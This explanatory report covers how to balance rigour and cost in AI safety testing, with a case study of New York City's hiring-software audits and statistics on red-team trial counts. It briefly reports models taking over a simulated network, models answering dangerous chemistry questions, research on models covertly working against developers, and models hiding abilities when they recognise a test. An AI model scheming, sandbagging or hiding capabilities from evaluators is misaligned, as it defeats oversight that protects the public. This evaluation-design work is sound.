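# Balancing the rigour of AI safety tests against the ease of running them

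## What the trade-off is and how a test regime fails at each end

An AI safety test, which researchers usually call an evaluation, checks whether an AI model could cause serious harm or whether the protections around it work. The tester gives the model questions, tasks or a simulated environment to act in, then records and scores what it does. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as the large language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A regulator who wants these models tested would like tests that measure safety well and are cheap and simple to run, but these goals often conflict.

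A test of dangerous capability measures what a model can do when nothing restrains it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, switched off the safeguards of several OpenAI models and gave them the sole objective of taking administrative control of the part of the network that holds the research. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

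A test of safeguards measures whether the version of a model that the public would use refuses to help with harm. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or ill. Scale AI wrote it with the US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale ran it on roughly 30 models and found that models which recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it most of the time, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

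Other tests look at what the model does without anyone asking for harm. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, is examining whether OpenAI's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A test produces a score. It becomes part of a test regime once someone has decided which models must take it, who runs it, what counts as passing and what happens to a model that fails. Cars have such a regime. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the US road safety agency runs cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards. Frontier AI has many tests but far fewer rules for applying them and acting on the results. The Zero Energy result, for instance, does not determine what OpenAI must do next.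 AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a long-term aim of deciding in advance which results would put a model over a danger threshold and so trigger protective action.

A test regime exists to provide safety assurance, which is justified, evidence-based confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is unclear how much assurance current tests can provide. AISI judged the science "too nascent" for outside testers to certify a model as safe. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation nonprofit METR, said that politicians and executives were converging on testing models for danger, a plan that might depend on tests that did not yet exist.

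### Anthropic's statement of the problem

In March 2024, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*, which called for AI systems to be tested by organisations other than their developers and described two ways a test regime can fail. If the tests are easy to administer but do not accurately measure safety, the regime risks achieving nothing "substantive or helpful". If they measure safety accurately but are hard to administer, the regime favours companies with greater resources and leaves smaller ones less able to take part. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, an earlier response to a US government consultation opened in 2023, similarly asked for auditors able to carry out "robust but lightweight assessments".

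The second failure arises because a thorough evaluation takes about the same specialist work whether the model's developer employs fifty people or five thousand, so the burden is far greater for a small firm. Anthropic assumes that any regulation burdens those who enforce it as well as those who must comply, and it wants governments to fund the bodies that build and check the tests. To limit the burden, it mostly proposes narrowing the scope of testing, with a small set of mandatory tests that apply only to the largest systems and a quick automated stage before the thorough one.

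Anthropic is one of the companies that such a regime would regulate. A developer has an obvious reason to ask for tests that are easy to administer, but a rich developer may also have a reason to ask for demanding ones, because they keep rivals out. The post discusses this danger as regulatory capture, in which a company bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage, and gives a well-capitalised AI developer as an example of a company able to do so. It argues that testing capacity independent of large companies lowers the risk, and that industry-led consortia tend to favour approaches with high compliance costs. On the separate issue of models released openly for anyone to download, it concedes that Anthropic is "not an impartial actor".

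Those admissions don't remove Anthropic's conflict of interest. Readers can still rely on the description of the two failures, since anyone can check it against actual tests. Its view of where the balance should fall deserves more suspicion, because Anthropic has money at stake on that question.

### Rigour and ease are separate scales

Rigour is how well a test's result supports the conclusion that someone draws from it, and ease is how few resources it takes to get that result. A test can be high or low on either, so a test that takes more resources isn't necessarily more rigorous, though the term "trade-off" can suggest that it is.

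DualChem is fairly easy to run and informative. Experts had to write its 600 questions and reviewers with doctorates had to check them, but each new model only has to answer the same set. Scale kept the questions private so that no model could have learned them in training. Even the test's makers learned something new from the results. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, told FedScoop that the gap between flagging a question and refusing it surprised her most. But the test only measures what models will answer, not whether a novice could make anything dangerous with the answers.

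A test can be easy to run and show almost nothing. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave AP the example of an AI agent (a model that carries out a multi-step task on its own) booking a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the final booking was correct. That check is quick, but an agent can pass it after making a huge mistake along the way.

A test may be very hard to build but easy to repeat, as the Zero Energy cybersecurity test was. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), with help from a US security company and a review by the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence authority. The test was informative, completely separating two generations of models. Nearly all the difficulty was in building it. Help Net Security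 puts the median run at 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which are trivial sums for a government.

People tend to overlook that a test can be burdensome and still show little. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release, narrowed its work to fit, and then got four. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. Even a short evaluation requires scarce specialists and access to an unreleased model. An alarming result from those four days would still have counted, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

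The effort spent building a test is also a poor guide to how good the test is. BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, took about two and a half person-years to build. Anthropic acknowledged that tests of this type give useful signals, but pointed out that people don't normally ask chatbots multiple-choice questions.

### The basic measures, with numbers

Suppose a regulator has 100 models to judge. Ten are dangerous and 90 are acceptably safe, but nobody knows which. The regulator can put them all through a quick test or all through a thorough one.

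| | Quick test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged, of 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Dangerous models cleared (false passes) | 6 | 1 |
| Safe models flagged, of 90 (false alarms) | 9 | 9 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 90% |
| Models cleared in all | 87 | 82 |
| Burden per model, in staff-days | 3 | 60 |

The detection rate is the share of dangerous models that a test flags. A false pass is a dangerous model that the test clears, so the false-pass rate is one minus the detection rate. It is 60% for the quick test and 10% for the thorough one. A false alarm is an acceptably safe model that the test flags, and here both tests have the same false-alarm rate, nine in 90.

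Burden means everything that a test imposes on the developer, the tester and the regulator, including staff time, money, delay, disruption and the access to the model that the developer has to grant. The table counts only staff time. The thorough test takes 6,000 staff days rather than 300 and catches five more dangerous models, which is 1,140 extra days for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a dangerous model would do once released. The extra work is justified if the model would help somebody start an epidemic, but the regulator has better uses for the staff if it would only produce some offensive jokes.

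A test is informative if its result should noticeably change one's estimate of how dangerous a model is. Before any testing, a model picked at random from the 100 has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Six of the 87 models that pass the quick test are dangerous (about 7%), compared with one of the 82 that pass the thorough test (about 1%). Passing the quick test therefore barely changes the estimate, and a regulator who announces that such a model "passed its safety test" gives the public far more confidence than the result justifies.

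Validity is how well a test measures what it is used to judge. The same test can have high validity for one conclusion and low validity for another. Zero Energy is good evidence that the two Astra models can break into a small network on their own. It is weaker evidence about a real company under attack, because the network had no human defenders, some of its protections were off, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The result could also understate what the models can do. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post, and a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the same models.

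No regulator has a table like the one above for a real test, because filling it in requires knowing which models are actually dangerous. The detection rates of real tests are estimates, and for some tests nobody has made one.

### Why one failure is loud and the other quiet

Developers notice a burdensome test straight away because they pay for it and wait for it, and they have every reason to complain to the regulator. False alarms also come to light this way. In the example, nine developers of safe models have grounds to contest the result, whichever test the regulator picks. Nobody contests a false pass, because the developer wanted to pass, the regulator has a record of compliance to show, and the public sees a tested model. An official who compared the two tests by their pass rates would prefer the quick one, which clears 87 models where the thorough one clears 82, although the five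 extra passes are dangerous models that it missed.

People eventually discover that a test is uninformative when a model that passed it causes harm, which may happen years later or to people far from the developer. Even then, one accident is weak evidence against the test, because a good test also occasionally passes a dangerous model.

A regulator who responds to complaints will keep making the test easier, and complaints will fall as the test measures less. An accident may then prompt much stricter rules. Anthropic warned in 2024 that major incidents tend to bring "knee-jerk" rules that are both stifling and ineffective, and that rules are hard to remove once passed. Anthropic has an interest in giving this warning, because it would rather help write the rules early, but the mechanism is plausible. It means that a regime that starts out too easy can become burdensome without ever having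 been informative.

Small developers who stay out of the market because of the cost of a test don't file complaints. The complaints a regulator receives come mostly from companies large enough to have stayed, so they are a poor measure of the damage to competition.

### Who tests frontier models in late 2026

Developers test their own models and publish some of the results on release, in reports called system cards. In the United States the government's tester is CAISSI, which AP describes as having $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget), no permanent leader and no recent published research. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Britain's AISI tests models before launch, but it has no legal power to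 demand them and relies on the developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The European Commission's AI Office has had legal powers since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For cyber risks, it has engaged a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini (ITPro, *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*). The remaining testers are private evaluators, of which there are a few dozen worldwide by one estimate that NPR cites. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire have agreements to work inside OpenAI, on terms that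 look much more restrictive than its chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The consulting firm Accenture has a similar arrangement at Anthropic.

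## New York City's hiring-software audits, a test that was easy to run

Most arrangements for testing frontier models are voluntary or very new, so evidence of how mandatory testing works in practice has to come from elsewhere. New York City has enforced a testing requirement for hiring software, Local Law 144, since July 2023. The required test is simple enough to do on a spreadsheet, and academics and state auditors have studied the law's results. Because the test concerns fairness in hiring, the case is evidence about how to design a testing regime, not about catastrophic risk from AI.

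### What the law requires

Many employers use software to score, rank or filter job applicants. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* lets an employer screen candidates with such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines can reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

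The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. Auditors don't need the department's approval, but they can't have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The audit normally uses records of real applicants, which employers using the same tool can pool. If there are too few records, the auditor can use "test data" instead, and the department hasn't specified what that data should look like.

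The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups can publish the result and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

### The impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool advances. Dividing that by the rate of the most selected group gives the impact ratio. Suppose that 400 men and 300 women apply for a job and the tool advances 120 of the men and 66 of the women:

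- Selection rate for men: 120 / 400 = 30%
- Selection rate for women: 66 / 300 = 22%
- Impact ratio for women: 22% / 30% = 0.73

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on a group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination. The tool in the example falls below the threshold, but would have met it if it had advanced six more women. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule, but employers know that regulators and courts may apply it to the numbers they publish.

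The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. Ratios for small groups are unstable. In the city's worked example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group, and one more selection would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. That removes some noise, but the audit then gives no result for the smallest groups.

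Some tools score each candidate and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio is 1.00. But employers choose their own cut-offs. If an employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 18 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.11, while the audit result is still 1.00.

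### What a good ratio can hide

The ratio measures how many people from each group advance, regardless of whether they would do the job well. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 40 in each group would do the job well, and two tools and a lottery each advance 40 men and 40 women.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Lottery (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio for women | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Suitable men advanced, of 40 | 36 | 36 | 16 |
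| Suitable women advanced, of 40 | 36 | 20 | 16 |
| Unsuitable people advanced | 8 | 24 | 48 |

Tool B rejects half of the suitable women but only a tenth of the suitable men. The lottery picks applicants at random. All three get a perfect ratio, and an auditor could only tell them apart by finding out which applicants were suitable, which is much more work than calculating the ratio. Following up the people hired isn't enough, because it leaves out everyone the tool rejected.

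A low ratio can mislead too. If 50 of the men and 30 of the women were suitable and a tool advanced exactly those 80 people, the ratio would be 0.60 even though the tool had made no mistakes.

Gerchick and colleagues found that the test data in some audits was made up of invented applicants with randomly generated scores. Random scores tend to give every group a similar rate, however the tool would treat real people. About 16% of the audit reports they collected used test data of any kind.

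Real records also have gaps, because some applicants don't state their sex or race. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants. If a tool advances 30% of men and 78 of 300 women, the ratio is 0.87. If it also rejected 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's rate would drop to 78 out of 350 and the ratio to 0.74. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty in ratios published to two decimal places.

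The audit also leaves out age and disability. In 2023, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) reached its first settlement in an algorithmic hiring case, over software that automatically rejected all older applicants. That software could still have had perfect ratios for sex and race.

### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the students recorded 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted a report. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. It also drew on a list that included employers already known to have posted reports,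 so 5% is, if anything, an overestimate.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 51% of the weight and an interview 49% is covered, but one that weights the two equally is not, provided that the score never overrules anything else. Only the employer knows how it uses the score, and nobody outside has a formal way to challenge its answer, so the figures don't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law.

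An employer with no report on its website may therefore have no such tool, have decided that its tool is out of scope, not have heard of the law, or still be waiting for an auditor. It may also have posted the report somewhere obscure or kept an audit's result to itself. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

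Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but employers chose what to publish, and those with poor results had reason not to. Wright and colleagues put the largest possible fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant bring a far more expensive case. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These accounts are not measurements, but they are consistent with employers' incentive to withhold poor results.

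Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and reported that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure is much higher than the earlier one mostly because it counts audits rather than ratios, and a single audit can contain many ratios (23 in the city's worked example). If nine in 386 ratios were low and scattered at random, about 42% of audits that size would contain at least one. The later collection therefore makes the tools look somewhat worse, though it too includes only what employers, vendors and auditors chose to publish.

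### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review describing the city's first two years of enforcement as "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, some of them possibly at the same company. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

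The department took those 32 companies from university and civil-liberties researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so its check could not have caught an employer that had published none.

For the rest, the department relied on complaints, and it received few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Helpline staff told one caller to complain to the employer. Better call handling would only partly solve this, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to call.

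Lack of expertise was part of the problem. The department acknowledged having limited technical knowledge but made little use of the help available from the city's technology office, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The extent of its powers is less clear. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law does not let it investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller found that it could do so but rarely did.

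The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to research why complaints were so few, or to commit to fully investigating the potential violations. DLA Piper's account of the findings agrees with Timko and Schmidt's, though both sources have something to gain if employers expect a crackdown. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt write for a consultancy that carries out these audits.

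### Changes in 2026

Enforcement capacity has grown since then. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450, and that in September Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on 1 October the department and two other city agencies declared that relying on an algorithm does not excuse breaking the law. It is too early to say how much of this effort will go into hiring software. The department's record settlement of the year, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay.

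In November, WilmerHale still described the audit law's main requirements in their original form. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, and the findings may eventually give the council grounds to revise those requirements.

A change in state law may make employers even less willing to publish. In December 2025 New York expressly recognised discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, without proof of intent, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Federal agencies have been moving away from such claims. A poor ratio is useful evidence for such a claim, so the state change gives employers more reason to fix a biased tool, but also more reason to hide its audit.

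### Which faults a better test would have cured

The audit rules used a narrow measure and let employers decide whether they were covered, and the city hardly enforced them. A better test would have fixed only the first problem. Auditors could have compared how often a tool rejects suitable people in each group, used each employer's real cut-off and refused invented data. This would have cost more and made no difference to an employer that published nothing.

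Suppose that 100 employers each use a biased tool, that ten of them publish an audit, and that an audit detects bias 40% of the time. The public would learn of four biased tools. Raising the detection rate to 90% would increase that to nine, while getting 80 employers to publish the weaker audit would increase it to 32. These numbers are invented, but when so few employers publish, getting more of them to publish exposes more bias than improving the test. A more revealing test might also lead fewer employers to publish, because they would have more to fear from the results and more reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. It would also have been harder for the department to check, and the department already struggled to check the division in the existing audits.

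Wright and colleagues would require audits of any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want a central public collection of audits, so that nobody has to search hundreds of websites. Neither change would make the test harder to run.

There is a reasonable case for the law as a first step. Wright and colleagues think its main benefit is making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. Some employers gave up the tools even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That reduces bias from algorithms, but it may not reduce discrimination, since the people who replace the software may be just as biased and nobody audits them. The law also created work for at least 11 auditing firms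 and made enough results public for researchers to find the flaws described here.

The value of a first step depends on whether lawmakers use what they learn from it. Connecticut drew on New York City's law for its own rules on hiring software, which take effect in October 2027. Connecticut's rules require employers to tell applicants about the tools but do not require a bias audit.

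## Deciding what a pass must show and how many trials that takes

New York City's lawmakers required an audit without deciding what a good result would prove. A regulator who wants a pass to mean something has to begin by writing down the exact claim that it will support. Suppose a tester sends a model 300 requests for help with serious crimes and the model refuses them all. The regulator might want to announce any of these:

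- The model refused these 300 requests.
- The model fails less than once in 10,000 uses of this kind.
- The model cannot help a novice do serious harm.

Accurate records and honest grading are enough to show that the model refused these 300 requests, but not how it would respond to the 301st. A claim about 10,000 uses is mostly about requests nobody has tried, so supporting it takes far more than 300 requests, chosen independently of one another and typical of the use in question. Statisticians at NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its "generalized accuracy".

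The claim about novices is about what the model can do. A refusal is poor evidence that the model can't help, because it may give the same help to someone who asks differently. Better evidence would come from experts trying hard to extract the help with the safeguards switched off. The most direct evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigns novices to work with or without the model and compares how far they get.

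Official guidance covers only part of this decision. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends defining the objective before running any tests, and warns that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, excludes the interpretation of results from its guidance on automated tests.

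### The rule of three

If a model fails in a share p of uses, its chance of passing all n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. A tester who sees 300 trials without a failure can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The bound for n trials is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

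| Failure rate to rule out | Clean independent trials needed | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 10 |

When a model passes every trial, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. After 30,000 trials without a failure, that bound is 1 in 10,000, so a model used a million times a day could still fail 100 times a day. A regulator who wants 99% confidence must use 4.6 instead of 3, which raises the number of trials needed for the same bound to about 46,000.

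The 95% means that a model at the limit would pass only one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a model which passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that also depends on how many bad models take the test.

Requiring zero failures also produces false alarms. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a tenth of the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. If the regulator allows one failure, the test needs 473 trials to support the same 1% bound, and the chance of flagging this model drops to 8%. The regulator has to set the allowance in advance. A tester who plans 300 trials and excuses one failure after seeing it can support a bound of only about 1.6%.

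### What a clean red-team result proves

Red-teaming means attacking a model to see whether it can be made to misbehave. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out which claims the results support. It builds on the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in a medical journal in 1983. Kaur supposes that a model fails either at a worrying rate or at half that rate, which counts as acceptable, and asks how much more likely the better model is to produce a clean result.

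A clean run, meaning one with no failures, can be strong evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. Suppose a model's failure rate on such requests is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean run is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so someone who started with even odds should end up only 7% sure that the model has the higher rate. If the possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, and the same person should still be 44% sure that the model has the higher one.

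Seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined are large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence, but none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. This compares only the sets' sizes, since one measures whether models refuse harmless requests and another is a multiple-choice quiz.

Kaur concludes that for sufficiently rare harms no benchmark of feasible size can provide useful evidence of safety, and that regulators should rely on other evidence. If a tester can run at most 100,000 trials, and a clean result (one with no failures) has to at least double the odds that the model is safe, the boundary is roughly 1.4 failures in 100,000. The mathematics is sound, but the 100,000 is an assumption, and a tester who could run a million trials would lower the boundary to a tenth of that rate. The number of trials needed also depends on setting the "acceptable" failure rate at half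 the worrying one. With a worrying rate of 1%, it takes 458 trials to make a clean result ten times likelier from the acceptable model than from the worrying one, but about 230 would be enough if the better model almost never failed.

One of Kaur's conclusions is weaker than it sounds. The paper argues that when harm is common, a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a test with one, by a factor of 1.4 for AdvBench at a 1% rate. But at that rate the worse model should fail about five times in 520 requests and the better one two or three times, so a single failure is also evidence that the tested model is the better one, as Kaur acknowledges. For AdvBench, only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27% is it true both that the two results favour different models and that the test with no failures is the stronger evidence. This doesn't give a regulator a reason to ignore a failure.

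One harmful answer that testers can reproduce disproves a claim that the model "cannot" give it, whereas finding none barely supports the claim, because a capable model might also refuse nearly every time. Kaur proposes a positive control, which means attacking a model known to have the capability to see how often the attack reveals it. Suppose a team of experts succeeds in 90% of its campaigns against such a model, and wrongly reports success in 10% of campaigns against a model without the capability. One unsuccessful campaign against a new model then divides the odds that it has the capability by nine. If the two rates were 90% and 85%, the odds would fall by only a third. Kaur invented these rates to illustrate the principle. Real ones would be hard to measure, especially if a model hides its abilities when it recognises a test.

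An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial rather than 100. A second trial means starting again, preferably with a different expert.

Kaur leaves trials with human novices to later work. By the rule of three, if none of 100 novices using the model succeeded, the success rate for such people could still be as high as roughly 3%, so the trial would fall well short of showing that novices cannot succeed with the model.

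### Estimating rare failures with access to the weights

Testers can sometimes estimate how often a rare failure occurs without waiting for it to turn up. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it often gives harmful answers, then correct for the alteration. Suppose half of the altered model's answers to a request are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The original's failure rate on that request is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

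This weakens Kaur's conclusion for anyone who has the model's weights, the internal numbers that define it, but outside testers often don't have them. Angell and colleagues also tried the method only on fairly small open models answering single messages, and each estimate applies to one wording of one request. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, would give a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes about once in eight million tries. When they reworded it to ask for the leading method of encouraging xenophobic stances, the estimate rose to 28%. The one-in-eight-million figure is uncertain because they checked their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but the increase is still far too large to ignore.

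Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest failure rate among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. They assumed that the new requests came from the same source as the test requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true rate 72% of the time.

### Why related requests count for less

The rule of three requires independent trials, but test writers often produce many requests by rewording a few templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds little evidence. The standard correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per template and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For example, 300 requests made from 30 templates, with ten versions of each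 and a correlation of 0.1, count as 300 / 1.9, or about 158 independent trials. If the model passes all 300, the upper bound on its failure rate is then about 1.9% instead of 1%. This correction is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect using school mathematics problems. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one selection of problems to another. When they came from ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. Margins of error that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates provided about as much information as 13 independent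 ones.

Programming tasks were much less closely related. Forty tasks from two software projects gave about as precise a result as 26 tasks picked at random. Neither is a safety test, but the two differ so much that testers have to measure the correlation for their own test. They may be able to do this in advance from old results. Qiu found that ten earlier systems' results on the programming test usually predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system to within 3%.

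Repeating the same request is the extreme case. If answers to the same request have a correlation of ρ, each request is worth at most 1/ρ independent trials, however often it is repeated. Suppose a tester collects 100 answers to each of 300 requests, and the correlation is 0.5. Each request is worth at most two trials, so the 30,000 answers are worth at most 600. They support a bound of about 1 in 200, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent trials would support. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 when AI graders judged the same item ten times, so ten judgements were worth fewer than two independent ones. The correlation for refusals may differ, but a tester can't assume that it is zero.

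### The bound applies only to the uses sampled

Suppose a model passes 30,000 trials in English, but 1% of its real use is in a language the test left out, and it fails half the time in that language. With a million uses a day, it would fail 5,000 times a day in that language alone, although the test results seemed to imply at most 100 failures a day. Running more trials in English wouldn't reveal this.

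Kaur compared the requests in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is a good reason not to apply the benchmarks' results to ordinary users. But it is only weak evidence about attackers, whose messages might look much more like the benchmarks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' messages to compare them with. Even with a perfectly representative sample, the grading might not measure the harm that the regulator cares about.

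### Asking each request once or many times

A tester who can collect 9,000 answers could send 9,000 different requests once each, or 90 requests 100 times each. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a shallow test with a deep one on the same 90 requests, five from each of 18 risk categories. The shallow test took three answers per request from each of four models. The deep test took up to 100, depending on how much randomness the models' settings allowed. Another AI model graded the answers.

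With 100 answers per request, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Google's Gemma 3N E4B failed 19.5%, though the two had looked about equally safe in the shallow test, scoring 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. For a test of 225 requests, Broadwater put the cost per model at $0.06 with three answers per request and $0.95 with 50. At that rate, 100,000 answers would cost less than $10, so for short answers the practical limit is how many unrelated requests testers can find.

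The extra answers probably weren't what revealed the gap between the models. Each safe answer scored 1, each one that failed to refuse clearly scored 0.5, and each harmful or incoherent one scored 0. Applying those scores to Gemma's 100-answer results gives about 0.88, well below the 0.978 from the shallow test. More answers make an average steadier but don't systematically lower it, and chance would typically shift a three-answer score by less than 0.02, so something else probably differed between the two stages.

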